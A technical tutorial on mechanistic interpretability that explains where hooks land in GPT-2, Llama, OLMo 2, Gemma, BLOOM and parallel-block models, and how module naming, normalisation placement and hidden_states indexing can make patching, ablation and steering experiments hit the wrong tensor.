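# Defining intervention locations across transformer designs: residual stream, head output and MLP output

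## The transformer block and the ways of reaching inside it

A large language model takes a text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and computes a probability for every token that could come next. Nearly all current models do this with a transformer, a neural network that passes one vector per token through a stack of similar layers, also called blocks. The vectors and other arrays computed along the way are the model's activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes mechanistic interpretability as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour. Much of this work involves recording an activation, or overwriting one and measuring how the prediction changes. An *intervention location* is the exact tensor (array of numbers) that such an experiment reads or overwrites.

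Researchers usually name these locations with phrases such as "the layer 10 residual stream", "the output of head 5" or "the MLP output". These phrases developed in work on GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, and the smallest GPT-2 is still the easiest model to learn them on.

### One block of GPT-2 small

GPT-2 small has 12 layers, numbered 0 to 11 in code. Each token has a running vector of 768 numbers, a width called d_model. The vector starts as an embedding of the token and its position, and each layer adds its output to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) calls this vector the *residual stream*.

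A block makes two additions, one from attention and one from a small feedforward network, the MLP (multilayer perceptron):

```
resid_mid  = resid_pre + Attn(LN1(resid_pre))
resid_post = resid_mid + MLP(LN2(resid_mid))
```

Here resid_pre is the residual stream as it enters the block, resid_mid is the stream after attention has added its output, and resid_post is the stream as it leaves the block. All three are 768 wide. The resid_post of layer 5 is the same tensor as the resid_pre of layer 6. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) states this explicitly, then uses whichever name suits the context.

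LN1 and LN2 are layer normalisations, which subtract the vector's mean, divide by its standard deviation, and then scale and shift each coordinate by learned amounts. GPT-2 is a *pre-norm* model because these normalisations come before attention and the MLP. The normalised vectors go only into those two components, and the residual stream itself stays unnormalised. The block is *sequential* because the MLP works on a stream that already includes attention's output, whereas some later designs run attention and the MLP in parallel.

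Published equations often leave out the normalisation step. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write attention as a function of the residual stream directly, after noting that the normalisation's learned weights can be folded into the next linear layer. *Weight Patching* (2026) keeps the normalisation in its update rule. The shorthand is harmless for theory, but it doesn't show that someone who wants to hook "the input to attention" must choose between two tensors, resid_pre and LN1(resid_pre), which have the same shape but different contents.

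Attention is the step that moves information between tokens. GPT-2 small has 12 attention heads per layer, and each works in a narrower space of d_head = 64 numbers. Writing x_i for the normalised vector at token i, and leaving out biases, one head computes:

```
q_i = x_i W_Q     k_i = x_i W_K     v_i = x_i W_V      64 numbers each
A_ij = softmax over j ≤ i of (q_i · k_j / √64)         one weight per token j
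z_i = Σ_{j ≤ i} A_ij v_j                               64 numbers
head result_i = z_i W_O                                768 numbers
```

The dot product of query q_i with key k_j determines how strongly token i attends to token j, and the softmax turns these scores into weights that sum to 1. These weights form the attention pattern A. The values v contain the content to be passed between tokens, and z is their sum weighted by A. The output projection W_O then maps z to 768 numbers, the width of the residual stream, so that the two can be added.

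Ordinary code performs the last step for all heads at once. It joins the 12 z vectors end to end into one vector of 12 × 64 = 768 numbers and multiplies it by a 768 × 768 matrix. Elhage and colleagues show that this equals cutting the matrix into 12 slices, one per head, multiplying each z vector by its slice, and summing the 12 products. Heads are therefore additive, and an experimenter can study one of them alone. Although each head's result is well defined mathematically, a normal forward pass never computes it.

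The MLP handles each token separately, with two matrices:

```
n = GELU(LN2(resid_mid) W_in)      3,072 numbers
MLP output = n W_out               768 numbers
```

GELU is a smooth function, applied to each number separately, that pushes negative inputs towards zero and leaves large positive ones nearly unchanged. Ferrando and colleagues reserve the word "neuron" for the outputs of such a function, so n is the vector of neuron activations. W_out has one row per neuron, and the MLP output is the sum of these rows, each multiplied by its neuron's activation.

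This difference matters when choosing a location. Elhage and colleagues point out that, ignoring normalisation, rotating the whole residual stream along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. There is therefore no reason to treat a single coordinate of the stream, such as coordinate 300, as a natural unit. A function applied to each number separately breaks that symmetry, which is why Ferrando and colleagues consider single neurons more likely to be individually meaningful.

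After layer 11, the model normalises the stream once more and multiplies it by an unembedding matrix to get one score, or *logit*, for each token in the vocabulary.

### Hooks and the two kinds of place they reach

A *hook* is a function that runs when the model computes a chosen tensor and can record or replace it. Most open models run in PyTorch, a programming library that builds networks out of *modules*. A module bundles learned parameters with a forward function that turns inputs into outputs, and it can contain other modules. For example, a GPT-2 block contains two normalisation modules, an attention module and an MLP module. According to PyTorch's *Modules* (2026), a forward pre-hook runs just before a module's forward function and a forward hook runs just after it. Either can return a new value, which the rest of the computation uses. The hook leaves the weights unchanged, so removing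 it restores the original model.

A hook can fail without an error message if it runs at the wrong time. A forward hook receives the module's input along with its output, but PyTorch's reference page for `torch.nn.modules.module.register_module_forward_hook` warns that changing the input there does not affect the forward function, which has already run.

The first kind of place to intervene is a *module boundary*, the input or output of a module. PyTorch's standard hooks can reach it without changing the model's code. The second kind is an *inner variable*, a tensor that exists only inside a forward function, where those hooks can't reach it.

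resid_mid shows what the difference costs. The block computes it with a plain addition, and no module returns it. It does appear as the input to LN2, so a pre-hook there can read it safely. Overwriting is another matter, since the block uses resid_mid twice, once as the MLP's input and once in the final sum. A pre-hook on LN2 that returns a replacement changes the first use only:

```
resid_post = old resid_mid + MLP(LN2(new resid_mid))
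```

That is a legitimate experiment, but it does not patch resid_mid. One way to patch resid_mid from module boundaries is to replace the attention module's output with the new resid_mid minus resid_pre, so that adding resid_pre gives the new resid_mid. Another is to change the forward function itself, as some interpretability libraries do.

The attention pattern is harder to reach because fast implementations merge the softmax with the sum over values and never store the full table of attention weights. For this reason, *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (2026) ran Qwen3-0.6B with "eager" attention, the plain implementation that does store it. *nnterp* (2025) presents a library with uniform names across models. It offers access to attention probabilities, but not for every model, because access depends on what the model's source code calls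 the variable. The format of a layer's output also varies, and can be a tensor in one architecture and a tuple (a bundle of several objects) in another.

In Hugging Face's widely used PyTorch code for GPT-2, the candidates in one block fall out as follows.

| Location | Definition | Numbers per token, GPT-2 small | Where a hook finds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| resid_pre | stream entering the block | 768 | block input |
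| normalised input | LN1(resid_pre) | 768 | output of first normalisation |
| query, key, value | x W_Q, x W_K, x W_V | 64 each per head | slices of one joint projection's output |
| attention pattern | A | one weight per visible token, per head | inner variable |
| z | Σ A v | 64 per head | input to the output projection, heads end to end |
| head result | z W_O | 768 per head | nowhere, unless extra code computes it |
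| attention output | sum of head results, plus a bias | 768 | attention module output |
| resid_mid | resid_pre + attention output | 768 | inner variable |
| neuron activations | n | 3,072 | input to the MLP's last projection |
| MLP output | n W_out, plus a bias | 768 | MLP module output |
| resid_post | resid_mid + MLP output | 768 | block output |

### Reading, ablation, patching and steering

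The simplest operation at a location is to read it by running the model and storing the tensor. Learning whether the tensor matters for the prediction requires changing it.

*Ablation* removes the information in the tensor, usually by setting it to zero or to its average over many prompts. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) uses zeroing and three related interventions: scaling the activation, adding noise to it, and replacing it with a reference value.

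*Activation patching* copies an activation from one run into another. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) traces the method to two papers of 2020 and defines it with a pair of prompts, one clean and one counterfactual: the experimenter runs the clean prompt, but at the chosen component and token substitutes the value from the counterfactual run. The copying can also go the other way. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, call it noising to put corrupted activations into a clean run and denoising to put clean activations into a corrupted one. They score denoising by how much of the clean behaviour returns:

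```
recovery = (y_patched − y_corrupted) / (y_clean − y_corrupted)
```

where y is the difference between the logits of the two possible answers. A score of 0 means the patch did nothing and 1 means it restored the clean answer in full. The authors caution that the score becomes unstable in small models that barely distinguish the two prompts, since the denominator is then close to zero.

*Steering* adds a fixed vector to an activation, generally multiplied by a strength that the experimenter picks.

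*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (Wessel, 2026) combined all of these on one task. Google's Gemma 2-2B receives rows of three arbitrary tokens in which the third repeats the first, and has to complete a new row by the same rule. It succeeds 99% of the time after ten examples and 1% of the time with none. Wessel recorded z for 16 of the model's 208 heads during ten-example runs and patched those values into runs with no examples, which raised accuracy to 56%. For steering, Wessel averaged head activity over correct ten-example runs, summed it over 29 heads, multiplied the sum by 25 and added the result to resid_pre at layer 12. Accuracy rose to 86%, compared with 0% for a random vector of the same length. With the steering vector still in place, zeroing z in nine heads that retrieve the answer cut accuracy to 13%.

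In Gemma 2-2B, z has 256 numbers per head and the residual stream has 2,304, so Wessel could not add the raw z vectors to the stream directly. Wessel first multiplied each one by its head's slice of W_O. The steering vector is therefore a sum of head results, even though the patches and ablations acted on z.

Timing also matters when patching during generation, because the model stores the keys and values for earlier tokens and reuses them. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* therefore distinguishes hooks that act only while the model processes the initial prompt from hooks that act again when it processes a later question, even though the tensor has the same name in both conditions.

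### One phrase, two tensors

The phrase "the attention output at layer 10" could refer to different activations in two papers, even if their models are closely related. Wessel's experiments include Qwen3-4B, and Rios-Sialer and colleagues use Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a later refresh of the same model. Both sweep across the layers, including layer 10. Wessel patches "per-head attention output", which an appendix identifies as z, before the output projection. Rios-Sialer and colleagues use "attention output" to mean the layer's whole attention output, after the projection and summed over heads.

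Qwen3-4B has 32 heads, a d_head of 128 and a d_model of 2,560. So Wessel overwrites 128 numbers for each patched head, and Rios-Sialer and colleagues overwrite 2,560 for the layer. Concatenating the 32 z vectors would give 4,096 numbers, not 2,560. In GPT-2 small, both totals are 768, so a shape check would not catch someone confusing the concatenated z vectors with a vector of size d_model.

How much the difference matters depends on the operation. Copying all 32 z vectors at a token has the same effect as copying the layer's attention output there, because the attention output is a fixed function of the z vectors. Copying one head's z is a much narrower intervention. The z vectors can't be recovered from a saved attention output, because the projection maps 4,096 numbers to 2,560. For ablation in GPT-2, zeroing the attention output also removes the projection's bias, which zeroing every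 z leaves in place.

The term "head output" is also ambiguous. *Weight Patching* uses it for the vector before the output projection, while *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) uses "attention head output" for a vector of the full width d_model. In GPT-2 small, the first vector has 64 entries and the second has 768.

A location needs an equation, a shape and a place in the order of computation. The equation does the most to identify the tensor, because one GPT-2 block contains at least eight different tensors with 768 numbers per token. Where widths differ, checking the shape is a quick way to test whether the code has found the tensor the equation describes. The order determines what an intervention can affect. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* defines a patched run as one in which the model computes its activations in sequence, substitutes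 the given value when it reaches a listed location, and continues from there. Overwriting resid_pre at layer 10 therefore changes that layer's queries and attention pattern, but overwriting the layer's attention output does not, because they have already been computed.

*How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026), a study of models that process images as well as text, defines each patch location in a few words. Its head patches replace a head's output "taken before the layer's shared output projection". Its residual patch at layer l replaces the input to layer l, with layer 36 meaning the input to the final normalisation. Its query patches act after the query normalisation and the rotary position encoding, two steps that GPT-2 does not have.

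## Fixing the residual stream at a given layer

In GPT-2 small, "the layer 10 residual stream" can refer to at least two vectors, the one that enters block 10 and the one that leaves it. They differ by what block 10 adds, so an experimenter has to pick one before writing a hook.

### Settling the index

Since each block's resid_post is the next block's resid_pre, the 12 blocks give the stream 13 distinct positions at block boundaries, counting both ends. Many papers number these positions instead of the blocks. Ferrando and colleagues write x⁰ for the embedding and xˡ for the stream after layer l, so their first layer is layer 1. Their x¹⁰ is the output of the tenth layer, which is block 9 in code. The conversion is short:

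```
position p  =  resid_pre of block p  =  resid_post of block p − 1
```

Position 0 has only the first of these names, and position 12 has only the second. A reader who takes x¹⁰ to mean the output of block 10 will hook x¹¹ instead, and the code will still run. Each block only adds to the stream, so neighbouring positions tend to hold similar vectors, and the mistake is more likely to change a result slightly than to ruin it.

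### What the hidden_states list contains

Many experimenters read the stream without writing a hook, because Hugging Face's library returns it as a list called `hidden_states` when called with `output_hidden_states=True`. According to Hugging Face's *Model outputs*, the list has one entry for the embeddings and one for the output of each layer, which makes 13 for GPT-2 small. The same page warns that the last entry may not match `last_hidden_state`, the model's final output, because some models normalise that output before returning it.

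So has the last entry in GPT-2 been through the final normalisation or not? A user of version 3.1.0 put this question to the library's forum in *Last layer hidden state*. The code for that version, in Hugging Face's *Source code for transformers.modeling_gpt2*, settles it. Stripped down, the loop is:

```
for i in 0 … 11:
    append stream to hidden_states     # resid_pre of block i
    stream = block_i(stream)
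stream = ln_f(stream)                  # final normalisation
append stream to hidden_states         # entry 12
```

The last entry is therefore normalised and the other 12 are not.

| Entry | Tensor in GPT-2 small | Position in Ferrando and colleagues' notation |
|---|---|---|
| `hidden_states[0]` | resid_pre of block 0 (token plus position embedding) | x⁰ |
| `hidden_states[1]` | resid_post of block 0, resid_pre of block 1 | x¹ |
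| `hidden_states[10]` | resid_post of block 9, resid_pre of block 10 | x¹⁰ |
| `hidden_states[11]` | resid_post of block 10, resid_pre of block 11 | x¹¹ |
| `hidden_states[12]` | ln_f(resid_post of block 11) | none |
| not in the list | resid_post of block 11 | x¹² |

This layout makes two mistakes easy. The first is to compute a steering vector from `hidden_states[10]` and add it with a forward hook on block 10. The vector came from the output of block 9, so it is added one block late. The second is to pass every entry through the final normalisation and the unembedding to see what the model would predict at each depth. This normalises the last entry twice, and the second pass changes the vector again because the normalisation has learned scales and shifts.

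The list is also an unreliable record of what an intervention did. Version 3.1.0 of the library stores the stream before it calls each block. If a pre-hook on block 10 returns a replacement, the model continues from the new tensor but `hidden_states[10]` still holds the old one. If the pre-hook edits the tensor in place, the stored entry changes too, because it shares memory with the edited tensor.

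Hugging Face's GPT-2 documentation now links to version 5.17.0, and newer versions of the library fill the list differently from version 3.1.0. Hugging Face's *Tracing model intermediate outputs* describes forward hooks that fire after each decoder block and store its first output. On its own, this would leave the last entry unnormalised, and the document does not state whether the library replaces that entry afterwards. In February 2026, a developer of the library, Cyrilvallez (2026), in *[core] Faster and thread-safe check_model_inputs implementation*, introduced the hooks to replace a scheme that rewrote the forward functions of submodules on every call. Under the old scheme, two threads running the same model could interfere with each other, and Cyrilvallez describes the outputs collected in a two-thread test as "fully random". The fix did not go into version 4.

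The library installs its new hooks the first time a call requests captured outputs, and leaves them in place. PyTorch runs a module's forward hooks in the order they were registered. If an experimenter registers an intervention hook on a block after such a call, it therefore runs second, and the list of captured outputs should show the block's output from before the intervention. The library's hooks also match only the exact block class that the model declares, so they never fire on a custom block class unless the experimenter changes the declaration too.

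It is quicker to test the last entry than to trace the code of each version:

```python
model = AutoModel.from_pretrained("gpt2").eval()
saved = {}

def save(module, args, output):
    saved["post"] = output[0] if isinstance(output, tuple) else output

handle = model.h[11].register_forward_hook(save)
out = model(input_ids, output_hidden_states=True)
handle.remove()

last = out.hidden_states[-1]
torch.allclose(last, saved["post"])               # True: raw resid_post
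torch.allclose(last, model.ln_f(saved["post"]))   # True: already normalised
```

Exactly one of the two comparisons should be true. The same test works on other models once the names of the last block and the final normalisation are changed.

### Where the normalisation sits

A layer index identifies the residual stream at a point between blocks, but designs differ in where they normalise, which affects what each block adds to the stream. In May 2024 Ferrando and colleagues wrote that early transformers normalised at the output of each block, while modern models consistently normalise before it. The following month Google released Gemma 2, which normalises both before and after each block, and later that year the Allen Institute for AI released OLMo 2, which normalises only after.

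Most of these models use RMSNorm, a simpler relative of GPT-2's layer normalisation that does not subtract the mean:

```
N(u) = g ⊙ u / √(mean(u²) + ε)
```

Here g is a learned vector of scales, ⊙ is elementwise multiplication and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Each normalisation in a block has its own g. With N for whichever normalisation the model uses, the three designs are:

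```
GPT-2, Llama       resid_mid  = resid_pre + Attn(N1(resid_pre))
                   resid_post = resid_mid + MLP(N2(resid_mid))

OLMo 2             resid_mid  = resid_pre + N1(Attn(resid_pre))
                   resid_post = resid_mid + N2(MLP(resid_mid))

Gemma 2, Gemma 3   resid_mid  = resid_pre + N2(Attn(N1(resid_pre)))
                   resid_post = resid_mid + N4(MLP(N3(resid_mid)))
```

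In all three, the addition comes last, so the stream stays unnormalised and resid_pre, resid_mid and resid_post keep their meanings. (Blocks that run attention and the MLP in parallel have no resid_mid.) The original 2017 transformer instead normalised the sum, as in N(resid_pre + Attn(resid_pre)), which rescales everything that earlier layers have written to the stream.

Unlike GPT-2, some transformers modify the attention module's output before adding it to the residual stream. The *module output* is whatever the code module returns, and the *contribution* is the vector that the component adds to the stream. In GPT-2 and Llama these are the same tensor. In OLMo 2 and Gemma they have the same shape but different values, because these models normalise the module output before adding it.

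Only contributions sum to the residual stream:

```
resid_post of last block = resid_pre of block 0
                         + Σ over blocks (attention contribution + MLP contribution)
```

Ferrando and colleagues describe a common method that uses this identity to measure how much each component raised or lowered a token's logit, by multiplying each term by the unembedding matrix. Their formula uses the outputs of attention and the MLP directly, which is correct for the pre-norm models they describe. For Gemma 2, it needs the normalised outputs instead. The first term is whatever enters block 0, which in Gemma is the token embedding multiplied by √d_model.

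A small example shows how the extra normalisation affects interventions. If a module outputs (3, 4), with g set to 1 and ε ignored, the root mean square is 3.54 and the module's contribution to the stream is (0.85, 1.13). Doubling the output to (6, 8) also doubles the root mean square, so the contribution doesn't change. Adding a steering vector (10, 0) to the original output gives (13, 4), and the contribution becomes (1.35, 0.42). This moves the stream by (0.50, −0.72), even though the steering vector's second coordinate is zero.

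A strength sweep at a Gemma module output can therefore be misleading. Scaling the output by any positive factor has almost no effect, which could be mistaken for evidence that the component doesn't matter. Steering there saturates because, as the strength grows, the contribution approaches a normalised copy of the steering vector and the original output's share approaches zero. Applying the hook to the output of the following normalisation avoids both problems.

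Some interventions have the same effect whether they are applied to the module output or to its contribution. Zeroing either one is equivalent because RMSNorm maps zero to zero. Copying the whole module output from another run is equivalent to copying the contribution, because the contribution is a fixed function of the module output. Replacing the tensor with its average does depend on the location, because the average of the normalised vectors generally differs from the normalised average.

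The extra step also affects single heads. Gemma 2 sums the head results to get the module output, then rescales that sum before adding it to the residual stream. A steering vector built by summing head results, like the one Wessel used on Gemma 2-2B, therefore lacks this rescaling unless the experimenter applies it. Removing one head also changes the root mean square used for rescaling, which changes the size of every other head's contribution.

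Module names in Hugging Face's code are not a reliable guide to these locations. Llama and Gemma 2 both have a module called `post_attention_layernorm`. In Llama, it is the normalisation before the MLP, and its input is resid_mid. In Gemma 2, it normalises the attention output before that output is added to the residual stream, so the module's output is the attention contribution. A script that hooks this module by name will run on both models but return tensors that don't correspond.

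The same ambiguity arises in TransformerLens, a library that wraps Hugging Face models and gives their hooks uniform names. In its `transformer_lens.model_bridge.generalized_components` package, `hook_attn_out` is an *alias*, a second name for an existing hook. By default it points to the output of the attention module, but the code that adapts the library to a particular model can redirect it. The documented example redirects it to `ln1_post.hook_out`, the output of a normalisation after attention, which is the contribution rather than the module output. The name alone therefore doesn't identify the tensor.

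### BLOOM: modules that return the stream itself

BLOOM, a multilingual model that the BigScience collaboration released in 2022, uses the same equations as GPT-2, including normalisation before each component, but its code performs the residual addition in a different place.

In GPT-2, the block calls the attention module and then adds the result to the stream. In BLOOM, the block passes the stream into the module as an extra argument called `residual`, and the module adds it before returning. TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/model_bridge/generalized_components/bloom_attention.py* (2026) reproduces this step by adding `residual` to the attention output after the output projection and before firing the output hook. According to a comment in the code, BLOOM's original attention also performs this addition inside the module.

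The MLP module takes the same extra argument and treats it the same way. In Hugging Face's implementation it ends by adding `residual` to the result of its last projection, and the block returns that sum. With dropout off, as it is outside training:

```
attention module output = resid_pre + attention contribution = resid_mid
MLP module output       = resid_mid + MLP contribution       = resid_post
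```

In BLOOM, someone who hooks the output of the MLP module to get "the MLP output" gets resid_post instead. The result has the expected shape, d_model numbers per token, and nothing signals the error. A quick check is to compare the MLP module's output with the block's output, since the two should be identical.

These equations assume that `apply_residual_connection_post_layernorm` is off, which Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* lists as the default. When it is on, the block passes the normalised vector as `residual`, so the stream is no longer a plain running sum.

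Zeroing the MLP module output in BLOOM deletes the whole residual stream at that token, including the embedding and everything that earlier layers added, so almost any layer would look indispensable. Patching the module output has a similar problem because it copies over the full state of the other run, so the recovery score is that of a residual-stream patch.

| Operation on the attention or MLP module output | GPT-2, Llama | OLMo 2, Gemma 2 and 3 | BLOOM |
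|---|---|---|---|
| set to zero | removes the contribution | removes the contribution | deletes the stream |
| multiply by 2 | doubles the contribution | almost no effect | doubles the stream |
| add a vector v | adds v to the stream | changes the stream by a rescaled amount | adds v to the stream |
| copy from another run | copies the contribution | copies the contribution | copies the stream |

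Adding a vector has the same effect in BLOOM as in GPT-2, so a successful steering experiment at this location doesn't reveal that an ablation at the same hook would go wrong.

Subtracting the `residual` argument from the module output can recover the contribution, but this loses precision. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in large models, representable values between 64 and 128 are 0.5 apart. If a coordinate of the stream is near 100, adding a contribution of 0.1 leaves it unchanged after rounding, so subtraction gives zero. Hooking the last projection inside the module avoids this, since its output is the contribution before the addition.

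The following table gives the corresponding places in Hugging Face's code for each design.

| Model | resid_mid | Attention contribution | MLP contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | input of `ln_2` | output of `attn` | output of `mlp` |
| Llama | input of `post_attention_layernorm` | output of `self_attn` | output of `mlp` |
| OLMo 2 | input of `mlp` | output of `post_attention_layernorm` | output of `post_feedforward_layernorm` |
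| Gemma 2 and 3 | input of `pre_feedforward_layernorm` | output of `post_attention_layernorm` | output of `post_feedforward_layernorm` |
| BLOOM | output of `self_attention` | output of `self_attention.dense` | output of `mlp.dense_4h_to_h` |

As with GPT-2's `ln_2`, a pre-hook on the module in the resid_mid column can read resid_mid but can't overwrite it. The workaround is still to substitute the new resid_mid minus resid_pre, but in OLMo 2 and Gemma that difference has to replace the output of `post_attention_layernorm`. In BLOOM, the attention module's output is already resid_mid, and the block uses it for both the MLP's input and the final sum, so the experimenter can replace it directly with the new value.

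TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Model Structure* mistakenly lists both `hook_resid_mid` and `hook_attn_out` as older names for `attn.hook_out`. In GPT-2 these are different tensors, because the attention output doesn't include resid_pre. The library's reference for its block class instead maps `hook_resid_mid` to the input of the second normalisation, which is correct for GPT-2. In BLOOM, however, `attn.hook_out` is resid_mid, so the name `hook_attn_out` is misleading there.

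### When the stream is a stack of vectors

All the models so far have one running vector per token, but Gemma 3n, a Google model for phones and laptops, keeps four. It uses AltUp (alternating updates), which widens the state passed between layers while attention and the MLP still work at the ordinary width.

Each block first mixes the four streams to predict a new value for each one. It then runs attention and the MLP on a single prediction, that of the *active* stream, and uses the change this produces to correct all four. Writing S_k for stream k, a for the active stream and F for the block's main computation, the core of the update is:

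```
P_k  = S_k + Σ_j p_kj S_j          predict every stream
y    = F(P_a)                      compute on the active one
S'_k = P_k + c_k (y − P_a)         correct every stream
```

The model computes the coefficients p and c afresh for each token. The three lines above omit further adjustments that Gemma 3n makes after the correction. "The residual stream at layer 10" is ambiguous in this design because the state entering block 10 is a stack of four vectors, while attention's normalisation receives P_a, a mixture of the four.

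TransformerLens has a separate block class for AltUp layers. Its `hook_in` and `hook_out` carry the whole stack of residual streams, with shape [number of streams, batch, sequence, d_model]. Its `hook_resid_pre` and `hook_resid_post` expose only the active stream, with the usual shape [batch, sequence, d_model]. If a user replaces the active stream at either of these two hooks, the library writes the replacement back into the stack.

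Existing scripts can therefore run on such a model without changes, but a patch at `hook_resid_pre` is weaker than in GPT-2, where copying resid_pre at every token copies everything the later blocks receive. In Gemma 3n, the patch replaces only S_a, and the prediction step immediately mixes the other three streams back in. If the patch fails to carry over a behaviour, the relevant information might have been in another stream. The nearest equivalent to the GPT-2 patch is to copy the full stack at `hook_in`.

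Attention and MLP contributions don't add up to the difference between the active stream's resid_post and resid_pre here either, because that difference includes the mixing terms and the coefficient c_a. After the last block, the model combines all four streams before the final normalisation, so the active stream's last resid_post is not the vector that the model normalises and passes to the unembedding.

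## Blocks that run attention and the MLP in parallel

A parallel block gives both attention and the MLP the stream as it enters the block, so the MLP no longer receives the same block's attention contribution:

```
resid_post = resid_pre + Attn(N1(resid_pre)) + MLP(N2(resid_pre))
```

resid_pre and resid_post keep their meanings, and the two contributions still add up to the difference between them. In published equations, a single term tells the designs apart. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, study mainly GPT-2 XL and write the MLP's input as the normalised sum of the stream and the attention output. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, edit the parallel models GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, and their equation leaves the attention output out of that sum.

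### Origin, speed and quality

Ben Wang and Aran Komatsuzaki introduced the design in 2021 with GPT-J, a model of 6 billion parameters. Its main benefit is more efficient training across several chips. When the chips split a layer's weight matrices between them, each one computes only a partial sum of a component's output. In a sequential block, the chips have to combine these partial sums after attention, before the MLP can start, and again after the MLP. In a parallel block, each chip adds its attention and MLP partial sums locally, and the chips combine the results once. *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (2023) gives this reduced communication as the reason for adopting the design.

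"Parallel" describes the block's equation better than it describes how the hardware runs the block. According to *The Case for Co-Designing Model Architectures with Hardware* (2024), the two branches do not run at the same time, and the speed-up comes from fusing them into one GPU operation.

*GPT-NeoX-20B* (Black, Biderman and colleagues, 2022) reports that the parallel design raised throughput by 15% in the codebase behind GPT-J, with comparable loss curves early in training. Google used the same design for PaLM, its 540-billion-parameter model of 2022. The PaLM paper, by Chowdhery and colleagues, reports roughly 15% faster training at large scale, a figure that *Simplifying Transformer Blocks* (2023) repeats. In PaLM's comparison runs, the parallel version was slightly worse at 8 billion parameters and no worse at 62 billion, so the developers extrapolated that it would not reduce quality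 at 540 billion.

Falcon's developers also found no measurable loss of quality. *First Attentions Last* (2025), which proposes a rival design, reports a less favourable result for small models. Its parallel version of GPT-2 improved training time by 34% on average on four GPUs but predicted text less well than the sequential original. The loss of quality from removing the link between attention and the MLP was smaller in deeper models, which fits the PaLM result.

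Cohere still used parallel blocks in 2025. *Command A* (2025) describes them as matching the standard block's performance with significantly higher throughput. The Llama, Gemma and OLMo 2 models in the previous section are all sequential. The design can vary within a model family, as with Microsoft's Phi-2, which is parallel, and Phi-3, which is sequential. In Hugging Face's GPT-NeoX code, `use_parallel_residual` switches the same block class between the parallel and sequential designs.

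### One normalisation or two

GPT-J normalises resid_pre once and passes the result to both branches. Black and colleagues meant to do the same in GPT-NeoX-20B, but an oversight in their code gave each branch its own normalisation. They noticed too late to restart training, and later small-scale experiments showed no difference in performance. Pythia, a suite of research models also from EleutherAI, inherited the two normalisations.

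| Model, in Hugging Face's code | Input to attention | Input to the MLP | Attention contribution | MLP contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | output of `ln_1` | output of `ln_1` | output of `attn` | output of `mlp` |
| GPT-NeoX, Pythia | output of `input_layernorm` | output of `post_attention_layernorm` | output of `attention` | output of `mlp` |
| Command A | output of `input_layernorm` | output of `input_layernorm` | output of `self_attn` | output of `mlp` |

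In GPT-J, attention and the MLP both take the output of `ln_1` as input, so overwriting that output changes both branches. To change the MLP's input alone, an experimenter needs a pre-hook on `mlp`. In Pythia, each branch has its own normalisation module, so a hook on either module affects only its own branch.

The name `post_attention_layernorm` is misleading in Pythia too. In Llama, a script can collect resid_mid from this module's input. The same script will run on Pythia, but it will return resid_pre for every layer.

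### Why there is no resid_mid

An experimenter can still compute resid_pre plus the attention contribution, but no component of a parallel model takes that sum as its input. The sum is no more the middle of the block than resid_pre plus the MLP contribution is. Hugging Face's code for GPT-J and GPT-NeoX doesn't compute it even as a temporary value, because the block adds the two contributions together first and then adds resid_pre.

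In a sequential block, resid_mid is a bottleneck, because everything the model computes later depends on it. Copying resid_mid from another run at every token therefore reproduces the other run's prediction. The workaround from the first section, which replaces the attention output with the new resid_mid minus resid_pre, has a different effect in a parallel block. If m* is the sum taken from the other run, the result is:

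```
sequential   resid_post = m* + MLP(N2(m*))
parallel     resid_post = m* + MLP(N2(resid_pre))
```

The second line combines the other run's stream and attention contribution with the current run's MLP contribution. The code runs and gives a recovery score, but the score measures the effect of this mixture of two runs, not the effect of patching a state of the model. The experimenter can instead copy resid_pre, resid_post or either contribution, all of which the model computes.

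TransformerLens omits `hook_resid_mid` from parallel blocks. Its reference page *transformer_lens.model_bridge.generalized_components.block module* defines a separate class, `ParallelBlockBridge`, for GPT-J, NeoX, Pythia, Phi, Cohere, CodeGen and some Falcon variants. The older `HookedTransformer` class also omits the hook for these models. Leaving it out is safer because the alias used for sequential blocks would return `resid_pre` in Pythia.

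### Ablating attention in each design

A block with a two-number residual stream and no normalisation shows the difference. Its resid_pre is (1, 2), and attention adds (3, 0). The MLP has one neuron, whose activation is the first coordinate of the MLP's input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. The MLP adds this activation to the second coordinate of the stream.

| Block | Attention | MLP's input | Neuron activation | resid_post |
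|---|---|---|---|---|
| sequential | intact | (4, 2) | 4 | (4, 6) |
| sequential | set to zero | (1, 2) | 1 | (1, 3) |
| parallel | intact | (1, 2) | 1 | (4, 3) |
| parallel | set to zero | (1, 2) | 1 | (1, 3) |

In the sequential block, the ablation lowers resid_post by (3, 3). The first 3 is attention's contribution, and the second is the resulting drop in the MLP's output. In the parallel block, the ablation lowers resid_post by (3, 0), because the neuron's input never included attention's contribution and so its output doesn't change. The next block's attention and MLP receive the altered stream in both designs.

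To find out whether an unfamiliar model runs attention and the MLP in parallel, one can zero the attention output at one layer and compare that layer's MLP output before and after. In a parallel block, the two MLP outputs are identical.

### Paths and circuits

A *circuit* is a subset of a model's components and connections that accounts for a particular behaviour. Researchers usually search for circuits in a graph whose nodes are heads and MLPs. An edge from a sender to a receiver means that the sender's contribution forms part of the receiver's input. *Path patching* changes what a sender passes to a chosen receiver without changing the sender's other routes.

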